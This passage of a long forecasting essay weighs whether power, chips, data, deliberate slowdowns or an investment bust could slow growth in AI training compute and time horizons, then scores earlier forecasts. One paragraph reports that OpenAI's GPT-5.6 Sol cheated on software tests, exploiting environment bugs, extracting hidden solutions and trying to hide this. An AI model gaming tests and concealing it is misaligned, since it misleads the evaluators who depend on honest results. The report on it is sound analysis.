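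The largest known training run by mid-2026 was Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI's estimate. The 2030 run would be 400 times as large. The table converts Epoch AI's 2024 ranges into multiples of Grok 4's training compute and shows when training runs would reach them if compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025.

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030, in multiples of Grok 4 | When fivefold growth would reach it |
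|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 20 to 600 | 2027 to 2029 |
| Electricity across many US sites | 40 to 4,000 | 2027 to 2030 |
| Chip production | 200 to 10,000 | 2028 to 2031 |
| Data | 120 to 400,000 | 2028 to 2033 |
| Unavoidable delays during training | 6,000 to 200,000 | 2030 to 2033 |

These dates assume that developers keep up the historical pace. Reaching 400 times Grok 4's training compute by the end of 2030 requires only about threefold growth a year from July 2025. If no one has trained a larger model by the end of 2026, the required growth will rise to about 4.5-fold a year.

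### Electricity and grid connections

Epoch AI estimated that the 2030 training run would need about 6 gigawatts (GW), more than 200 times the power used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. One gigawatt can supply about 750,000 US homes. According to Modern Power Systems, a later report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the run would need more than 4 GW.

The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, Epoch AI thought sites of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030. By November 2026, the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic had already reached 1.037 GW (Epoch AI, 2026).

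Current plans fall short of that pace. The largest site Epoch AI expects by 2028 is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at about 2.3 GW in the second quarter of that year. Growing from 1.0 to 2.3 GW in a year and a half means doubling every 16 months. At that rate, a single site would reach 6 GW in 2030, so electricity might delay the largest run by only months. Developers could also announce larger sites or spread a run across several. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* described a 10 GW run split between a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

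Getting a grid connection takes longer than building a data centre. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and companies typically ask for power within two years. But US power projects that began operating in 2025 had requested a grid connection a median of five years earlier (Fortune, 2026). The International Energy Agency estimates that grid queues could delay around a fifth of the world's planned data centres (EnergyNow, 2026).

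Many developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity from natural gas on site. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) finds that US shortages are local, not nationwide. Over the next two years, shortages are therefore more likely to delay particular sites than to stop overall growth. Electricity becomes a more serious limit towards 2030, when data centres could use 9–17% of the US supply, up from about 4% in 2023 (Quartz, 2026).

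### Chips and the share left to take

Chip production has so far kept up with Epoch AI's 2024 forecast. Epoch's central estimate was that a single training run in 2030 could use the equivalent of 100 million of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. Epoch assumed that one company could obtain 10–40% of the world's supply. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If that total keeps tripling every year, a company with a fifth of it would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by late 2028. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, the company would get there by mid-2029.

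The leading AI companies' growing share of the world's compute sets a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both companies grow at OpenAI's rate from a combined share of 20%, and the world total keeps growing threefold, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five.

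After that, they can grow no faster than the world's total. If growth fell from fourfold to threefold a year, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to 8.8 months under Whitfill and colleagues' model. To keep up fourfold growth, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

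Growth in the supply of computing power may also slow before then. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations. Financing could also limit growth, although Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to be the first limit (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026).

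### Data and training time

Text could become scarce sooner than chips. Longterm Wiki reports an Epoch AI estimate that developers will use up the roughly 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's estimate of the data available in 2030 also counts images, video and audio. Its range is very wide, partly because no one knows how much of the data will be good enough to use. At the low end, a lack of data would limit training runs to less than a third of the size Epoch AI expects by 2030. Text written by AI could add substantially to the supply.

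Recent progress suggests that running out of web text wouldn't stop AI from improving at programming or mathematics. In those fields, models can practise on problems that a program can mark, so developers can use more compute to produce new training material. They have no equally easy way to produce it for work that is hard to mark, such as choosing a research question or handling a dispute with a client. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to widen the gap between AI's performance on METR's tasks and on other work than to slow the trend METR measures.

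Developers have also raised training compute by running the same chips for longer. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because better algorithms appear in the meantime. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers used more chips to compensate.

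### Whether new methods arrive in time

Growth could continue despite these limits if researchers keep finding better methods. Reasoning models are the best recent example. Epoch AI found that on some benchmarks they were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models. Since reasoning models came out, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning.

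Those figures suggest that if gains from reasoning ended and nothing replaced them, METR's line would keep rising, but much less steeply. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about five index points, so the horizon would double roughly every ten months at 6 points a year, compared with a little over four months at 14 points a year.

Major advances are rare. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested in small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and others from earlier research brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and data, which researchers worked out in 2022. Both changes help more as models get larger.

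Counting reasoning models in 2024, there were three major advances in seven years, an average gap of three and a half years. If such advances arrive at random at this rate, there is about a 42% chance that three years will pass without one. This estimate is rough because people identify major advances in hindsight and disagree about which ones count. AI that does research could also make major advances more frequent.

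Better methods may not make up for a shortage of compute, because software progress could itself slow when growth in compute slows. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most software gains grow with scale in this way, they will shrink when compute stops growing. Ho finds this plausible but not settled, because the experiments were far smaller than real training runs.

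### Deliberate slowdown

Developers could also choose to slow down, or governments could make them. In December 2026 Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" because the United States has to stay ahead of China. But he also wrote that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". The Los Angeles Times article *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* reports that data centres became a major issue for many voters in the November elections, and that lawmakers in Washington and many states are drafting rules for AI.

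The effect on the trend would depend on who slowed down and how:

- If one company slowed down alone, METR's chart might barely change, because it follows the best models from any developer.
- If every company stopped training for six months, later milestones would move back by up to six months. The delay could be shorter if chip factories kept working and researchers kept developing ideas.
- If governments capped the size of training runs, software could still improve. With training compute fixed and software efficiency growing 2.8-fold a year, Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of γ implies a doubling time of about 18 months. At tenfold growth it would be eight months.
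- If companies kept their best models private, the public trend would flatten while AI inside the companies continued to improve.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown can differ from a forecast of what will actually happen. Suppose someone gives AI a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by a certain date if no one slows it down. They also see a 20% chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut that 60% to 10%. Their overall forecast should be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

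In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend asking how forecasts would change under different policies and levels of investment. A government can't tell from a single probability whether its decisions could change the outcome. They also warn that forecasts can influence the events they predict, as the CDC's Ebola projection probably did.

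The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that developers don't deliberately slow down. Someone who accepts all of the group's evidence but thinks a slowdown is likely should therefore consider 2027 less likely than the group does. If developers do slow down and the milestone arrives late, the delay alone won't show that the group misjudged the trend.

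## Whether an investment bust would interrupt progress

Compute has grown quickly mainly because companies have spent more on it every year. Anyone who extends the trend is therefore assuming that the money will keep coming, and by late 2026 many investors doubted that it would. Schrittwieser dismissed talk of an AI bubble as a failure to understand exponential growth, but AI could keep improving exponentially and still lose investors a great deal of money. Arguments about a bubble often mix up three claims:

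1. AI shares are overpriced.
2. Companies will cut their spending on AI.
3. AI progress will slow.

Share prices can fall without any cut in spending. By 19 November 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Yet Google's parent company, Alphabet, still planned to spend more in 2027 than in 2026. A spending cut would slow progress only to the extent that progress depends on spending. If someone gives a crash in AI shares a 60% chance, a deep spending cut after such a crash a 50% chance, and a clear slowdown after such a cut a 60% chance, the chance of all three is 18%.

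### The case for a bubble

Spending on AI has repeatedly exceeded forecasts. Hindustan Times' *The new maths* (2026) gives capital spending plans for 2026 of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $175 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, or about $745 billion in total. In January, analysts had expected only about $485 billion from these four companies and Oracle combined, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026).

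In January, the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that $2.9 trillion would be spent on data centres by 2028 (Milmo, 2026, *'We could hit a wall'*). It expected cash flow from companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft to cover only half of that, and the rest to come from sources such as private lenders.

Until recently, most of the big technology companies could pay for data centres with profits from their other businesses. That is now much harder. Alphabet's free cash flow (the cash its operations bring in, minus its capital spending) turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to Semafor's *Alphabet's free cash flow turns negative*. Сизов (2026), in *У гурті інвесторів у штучний інтелект з'явилися сумніви у вартості інфраструктури*, puts free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion for Alphabet's third quarter and minus $42.4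 billion for Amazon over 12 months. Meta's has turned negative too, according to Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*.

Analysts expected this squeeze to get worse. In July they predicted that the five companies' operations would bring in $340 billion more in 2027 than in 2025, but that their capital spending would rise by $534 billion, or $1.57 for every extra dollar coming in.

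Companies that spend more than they bring in have to use savings, borrow or sell shares. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026) reports that the largest data-centre companies issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. They also rent data centres that other firms build with borrowed money. These contracts often run for many years but let the tenant leave early, according to the *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. If a tenant left, the builder would still have to repay its lenders.

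Some of the industry's revenue comes from its own investments. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which fills its data centres with Nvidia's chips. Oracle has a contract worth about $300 billion to supply OpenAI with computing power, although OpenAI still loses billions of dollars a year. If a chipmaker invests $30 billion in a customer and the customer spends it all on chips, the chipmaker's revenue rises by $30 billion without any money coming from outside the industry. The chips do useful work, but such sales are poor evidence that banks, shops and hospitals will eventually pay enough to cover the cost.

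The Business Times also compares spending with revenue. Microsoft and Amazon, the only two of the big four that disclose AI revenue, make $60–70 billion a year from it and will invest about $400 billion in 2026. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because chips earn money for two to five years, by the newspaper's estimate. Spread evenly, $400 billion comes to $80 billion a year over five years or $200 billion a year over two, before electricity and staff. Some of the money also goes into buildings, which last longer, and into businesses other than AI. Even so, today's AI revenue would probably not pay for this year's purchases unless it kept growing.

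*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models how well-run companies could invest too much in a market that only a few will dominate. Each has a reason to invest early and heavily to become one of those few, even though much of what it gains is a rival's loss. In the model, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times that amount where demand responds less to price. Larger booms also end in deeper busts, partly because failing companies have to sell specialised hardware cheaply. The result depends on the assumption that only a few companies can win. The market may have room for more, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power profitably today.

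Milmo reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called parts of AI "kind of bubbly". Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees some irrationality in the boom. Both still expect the technology to keep improving, so they accept something close to the argument's first claim but reject its third.

### The case against a bubble

The best evidence against a bubble is how fast revenue has grown. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, according to Big Technology's *Eight Thoughts On Anthropic's IPO (And What Comes Next)*. By the end of October its annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) was $81 billion. That was $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic slides 9.1% to shrink IPO gain as AI trade unravels*. OpenAI's annualised revenue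 was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

A year earlier, the gap between spending and revenue looked much wider. David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, estimated the whole industry's revenue at tens of billions of dollars a year (Cahn 2025, in *AI in 2026*). Two companies together now take in about $130 billion a year.

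But their growth is not steady. OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly changed in October and November, and was nearly 20% below its own forecast for the quarter. Anthropic's growth slowed from 147% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and its customers have begun to watch their AI budgets more closely. Both companies have promised to buy far more computing power than they can pay for from current sales. OpenAI has commitments of about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Spread over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue. Anthropic has commitments of about $900 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype but Fails*.

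Demand for computing power also exceeds supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that even $220 billion of investment won't meet all the demand his company has in 2026, and he expects the same in 2027. Jassy has an interest in saying this, but a shortage would mean that data centres aren't standing empty. Some of the biggest customers, though, are AI companies that pay partly with investors' money, so the shortage could quickly become a surplus if investors stopped funding them.

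The technology analyst Benedict Evans told Milmo in January that the spending was large but not impossible, since oil and gas companies spend about $600 billion a year on extraction. Four technology companies have since announced plans to spend more than that together in 2026. Evans also argued that AI doesn't have to match human intelligence to transform advertising, search and software. That argument has held up better, because customers already pay for AI that falls well short of human intelligence.

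Anthropic's stock market listing in November tested how much investors would still pay. Its shares rose and fell sharply within about two weeks:

| Date | Price of one Anthropic share |
|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 |
| 24 November, early trading | $82.78 |
| Early December | About $120 |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* explains that the fall in Anthropic's shares was part of a wider sell-off in technology shares. The stock lost 26% between its first trade and 24 November, then gained about 45%. No plausible news about AI's abilities could justify both movements, which is a good reason not to measure progress by share prices.

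The money Anthropic raised matters more to the trend than its share price. The listing brought in a record $93.5 billion, and a private share sale another $26 billion. Anthropic keeps that money whatever happens to the stock, except what went to founders who sold shares. But the total is about 13% of its computing commitments. To meet them, the company will need much more revenue, more investors or both.

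Jim Masturzo, an investment manager, told the Los Angeles Times that AI companies are expensive but that this doesn't mean a bubble is about to burst. That seems a fair reading of the evidence on shares. Spending on AI is more fragile than revenue from it, because interest and lease payments stay the same when sales fall short, and lenders have relied on forecasts of rapid growth. Some borrowers could get into financial trouble even if spending on AI merely stopped accelerating.

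### When a technical stall causes the crash

A stall in AI progress could also cause a bust. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told Milmo that there is "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning a difficulty that researchers don't foresee and can't quickly solve. He thinks this could cause a financial crash because many investors expect AI to keep advancing at its present pace. But he considers such a stall unlikely and expects progress to continue.

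Cahn wrote in October 2025 that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments then proposed for the coming decade. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. On this view, a delay could cause losses even if progress never stopped. In December 2025 Cahn expected AGI in the 2030s at the earliest and warned that the data centres of the mid-2020s might be outdated by then. If a chip bought in 2026 is profitable to run for at most five years, a company that bought it in expectation of AGI in 2033 will have to buy again, and will need enough revenue from lesser AI to survive until then.

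Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, went further in early 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* reports his view that simply making models larger was bringing diminishing returns, and that the bubble would burst without major breakthroughs. METR's later measurements and its report on Anthropic are hard to reconcile with the idea that progress had stalled by then. But Russell's financial point doesn't depend on a stall, because an investment of $3 trillion needs very large profits, and better models won't necessarily produce them.

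What happened to OpenAI in the autumn is a small example of how this could happen. Its revenue stalled, largely because its new model, GPT-6.2, disappointed customers, and it then reduced both the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking. A model can disappoint customers even if it is technically better, since they may not want or notice the improvements. But investors see sales sooner and more clearly than they see time horizons, so weak sales can cut off funding even while the technology improves.

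An investment bust that follows a technical stall is not a separate reason to expect slower progress, because progress has already slowed by then. Someone who estimates a 15% chance of a stall and a 30% chance of a bust shouldn't add them to get a 45% chance of a slowdown, because some busts would result from a stall and others might hardly affect progress.

The crash could make the stall last longer, though, by taking away the money researchers need to find a way around it. Fiona Cincotta, a market analyst, told The Straits Times about a similar feedback loop. If companies build data centres more slowly, Anthropic may develop its models more slowly, which would reduce its future revenue and its value. That would then make it harder for Anthropic to pay for data centres.

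### From spending to compute

A fall in spending does not mean a fall in compute. Companies keep the chips they already own, and each year's purchases add to them. Suppose a company's compute has grown fourfold in the past year, so three-quarters of it is new. Suppose also that each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power every year, and that no chips wear out. If the company halves its spending, next year's purchases will add

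0.75 × 0.5 × 1.5 ≈ 0.56

times its existing compute. The total therefore still grows almost 1.6-fold. The table shows what happens in later years if spending then stays at its new level.

| Spending after the bust | Compute growth in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 2.1-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Halves | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Falls by 80% | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |

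If spending stayed flat, compute would double roughly half as often in the first year. A trend that depends on rapidly rising investment can therefore slow without a crash.

Leading AI companies might do better than the table suggests, because after a wave of bankruptcies they could buy chips or rent data centres cheaply. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could keep growing for a while by taking over capacity that other companies no longer wanted. But OpenAI and Anthropic could do worse than the table suggests if they ran out of money, since they depend on investors far more than Google or Microsoft does.

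### How much the doubling time would lengthen

Halving spending reduces compute growth to about 1.5-fold a year. To see what this would do to the time horizon, let D be the old doubling time and a the share of progress that comes from algorithms and would continue at the same pace. If the rest of the progress is proportional to the growth rate of compute, the new doubling time is

D / (a + (1 − a) × ln 1.5 / ln 4)

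The ratio ln 1.5 / ln 4 is about 0.29, because growth of 1.5-fold a year produces only 29% as many doublings as fourfold growth. With an old doubling time of four months, the formula gives:

- about 14 months if compute is the only driver (a = 0)
- about 6 months if algorithms supply half the progress and the bust doesn't affect them (a = 0.5)

Over two years, the horizon would grow 64-fold at the old pace, about 15-fold with a six-month doubling time and 3.4-fold with a 14-month one.

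The six-month figure is probably too optimistic, since researchers need compute to test new algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, the bust would slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth, and the doubling time would be about 14 months. The version that includes human staff, with their estimates for OpenAI, gives about 10 months if the research staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, but about 16 months if hiring stops. They think growth in compute and staff would probably slow together, because both depend on investment.

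Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but thought that more investment in algorithms would make up for part of the loss. That is plausible if companies run short of electricity or chips, because they would still have money to spend on research. In a financial bust, they would have less money for both compute and research. AI that does research could keep some of the work going after layoffs, but it also needs compute.

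No one in this debate has published a forecast of time horizons after a full investment bust. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, which moved a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033, is based on OpenAI's own spending plans, and these assumed continued growth. When the researchers allowed for diminishing returns to compute, even this mild slowdown delayed a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. The exact dates are now outdated, because Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 12-hour horizon, almost a third of a working week, by February 2026. But the result still suggests that the formula above could underestimate the damage from a bust. The researchers have also released a web tool that converts any path of compute spending, including a bust, into a forecast.

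*thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that cost will slow the trend even without a bust. It estimates that a five-gigawatt data-centre site would cost about $200 billion, including $140 billion for computing equipment. One such site would cost nearly as much as Amazon plans to invest in all of 2026, so few companies could then afford one several times as large. The post predicts that time horizons will exceed a month at 50% success by 2030–2032, but not at 80%, and that compute will grow more slowly after that.

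A bust would take time to show up on METR's chart. Data centres take about two years to build, and many of the sites due to open in 2027 and 2028 are already under construction. Developers also need months to train and release a model after the chips arrive. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress would also take months to adjust to slower compute growth. A crash in early 2027 would therefore have little effect on a forecast for mid-2027, but could make one for 2029 badly wrong. The bust would appear in companies' spending plans before it affected the models they release.

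### Railways and fibre-optic cables

The BIS report compares AI with earlier booms, including the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. In each case, investors put more money into a real technological breakthrough than it could return. When investment fell, the economy went into recession.

Britain's railway boom collapsed in 1847 and ruined thousands of investors. But companies had already started building many of their lines, and by 1850 they had finished enough of them to expand the network by more than half. The number of passengers also kept growing while spending fell.

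Telecoms companies repeated the pattern 150 years later. They invested roughly $500 billion in their networks in the late 1990s, according to The Business Times. By 2001 only a small, single-digit percentage of the fibre-optic cable in the United States was in use. WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of other companies collapsed, and by 2002 the Nasdaq had lost almost 80% of its value. The cables survived, and internet traffic eventually filled them.

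During the telecoms boom, internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but many in the industry believed it was doubling every 100 days, which had been true only briefly in the mid-1990s. Over three years, traffic grows eightfold if it doubles every year and almost 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days. Companies that had borrowed to serve the faster rate went bankrupt even though traffic was growing exponentially. AI companies could fail in the same way if their revenue doubled every year but their debts required it to double every six months.

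Pichai finds this history encouraging. He told the BBC that investors clearly put too much money into the early internet, but that no one now doubts how important it became. Engelsberg Ideas' *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (2026) suggests that AI, too, may prosper only after a crisis. Someone who buys a bankrupt company's data centre cheaply can charge customers less than the company that built it could.

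Chips left over after a bust would become obsolete sooner than railway lines or cables, which stayed useful for decades. The Business Times puts a chip's useful life at only two to five years because newer chips soon do the same work at lower cost. A bust could lengthen that life, though, since old chips would stay competitive for longer if manufacturers developed new ones more slowly.

These precedents are good evidence that people would keep using AI after a crash. Existing models would still work, and cheaper computing power might attract more customers. The precedents are weaker evidence about METR's trend, which tracks how capable the best models are rather than how many people use them. A railway could carry more passengers every year on existing track, but no one expects the time horizon to keep doubling every few months on a fixed number of chips.

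### The AI winters

AI research has gone through busts before, called AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for the British government's science funders that criticised the field for failing to achieve its aims. Britain then cut support for most of its AI research, and the US military's research agency also reduced its AI funding in the 1970s. The second winter began in the late 1980s. Companies had bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules written by human specialists, and found them expensive to maintain and prone to errors in unfamiliar cases. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987, and government funding fell again.

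In both winters, funding and research fell together. Governments had paid for much of the work, and AI had few satisfied customers whose spending could replace that money. Researchers who stayed in the field still made important advances, including better ways to train neural networks, the kind of system behind today's models. Computers also kept getting faster and cheaper because businesses and households bought them for reasons unrelated to AI, so researchers had far more computing power when interest in AI returned.

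That kind of outside help would be weaker now. AI companies are among the main customers for the most advanced chips, so if they stopped buying, manufacturers would have less money and less reason to develop the next generation. Chips would still improve, since phones and other computers need them, but perhaps more slowly than the 1.5-fold a year in the calculations above.

The AI winters resemble Bengio's scenario more than a purely financial crash, because the technology disappointed people before funding fell. There is no good precedent for AI suddenly losing funding while the technology was advancing rapidly, so we can't judge from history how well progress would hold up.

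The AI winters are still a better guide than the railways to the pace of improvement, because AI progress depends on continued research funding and ever larger amounts of compute. The air speed record stopped rising for a similar reason, when no one would pay for a faster generation of aircraft. But AI budgets are very unlikely to fall as low as they did in the winters. If the four largest spenders halved their 2026 plans, they would still invest more than $370 billion a year, and AI companies now have customers who would keep paying for useful models. A cut of that size would probably lengthen the doubling time from four months to between six and 16 months. Stopping the trend would take a much deeper cut, or a cut of that size combined with a technical barrier.

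## How forecasts from trends have turned out

By the middle of 2026, neither a technical limit nor a shortage of money had stopped the trend, so forecasts that extended it in 2025 can now be scored. Scoring them fairly means comparing each forecast with both the outcome and what other people expected at the time.

### Schrittwieser's three predictions

Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. This came true early by METR's measure, which is the length of task a model can complete with 50% success. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Lee notes was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 began at about five hours, below the predicted eight, but the interval for Claude Mythos Preview in May began at 8.5 hours.

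Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who joined METR in early 2026, reports results on individual tasks in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The task lengths are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

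OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was harder to score because it cheated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, it exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide this. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was counted, and trusts neither number.

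Schrittwieser's prediction was right for the chart he extended, but it fails on stricter measures. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% success at about four hours, half a working day. For real work inside AI companies, Naam's 80% figures are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

He also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026. On GDPval, the test he cited, this also came true early. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that graders had rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the expert's in 70.9% of comparisons. Extending a straight line through the scores of OpenAI's earlier models would have given about 46%.

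OpenAI's newer internal test, GDPval v2, uses longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on this test. That gain doesn't show how either model compares with a human expert.

Models do much worse when they have to find out for themselves what a job requires:

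- In October 2025, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety tested AI agents on real freelance projects. The best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of them, according to Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*.
- In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met every requirement on 3% of a set of projects that each involved weeks of work and thousands of emails, messages and files (The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*).
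- In July 2026, agents completed about a quarter of the tasks in a test from the University of California, Berkeley. Its designers wanted to check the claim that AI would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.
- In November 2026, the best model completed 12% of GDPx, a set of long assignments in eleven fields. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law (Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*).

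Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Measured against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop after their first attempt.

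Work can be mostly right and still not good enough to use. If an assignment has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only 12% of the time. If it met each one 97% of the time, that figure would rise to 54%. Low scores on tests that require work to meet every requirement are therefore good evidence that models did not match experts in 2026, but weak evidence about how long that will last.

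With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the expert-level prediction has come true for short, fully explained assignments but not for whole jobs. The prediction for the end of 2027, that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks, is still open. People are already repeating it in a stronger form. According to a video summary in the Learning Library, Schrittwieser predicts that AI will surpass human experts by 2027, which leaves out "frequently" and "many tasks".

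### What superforecasters and experts expected in 2022

The main alternative to extending a trend is to ask people with good judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the results for AI.

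For one question, superforecasters and experts forecast when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval that began in 2035. The experts' median was 2046.

Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

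The forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT came out. The forecasters knew about the trend. In their teams' written summaries, they mentioned the impressive recent progress and the possibility that larger models would keep improving. But some argued that expecting the trend to continue gave too much weight to the recent past and too little to AI's longer history.

Superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics, and Hadshar warned that there was little evidence their skill would carry over to AI. Some of their answers to a survey after the tournament were also inconsistent. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 3% chance that this would happen before 2100.

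### Forecasts for 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, had much better results. In late 2024 and early 2025 it asked people to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025, and 421 replied. Epoch AI later reviewed the answers.

| Measure | Latest figure in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
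| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

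The forecasts of test scores were mostly close, although four of the five results were higher than the median forecast. The forecast for Cybench was the furthest off. The forecasters' written explanations suggest that some of them hadn't extended the existing trend and had assumed that a hard test would stay hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Many reasoned that benchmark scores usually rise quickly to the maximum once they start climbing. That didn't happen, even though 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

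### Why Todd's verdict looks so different

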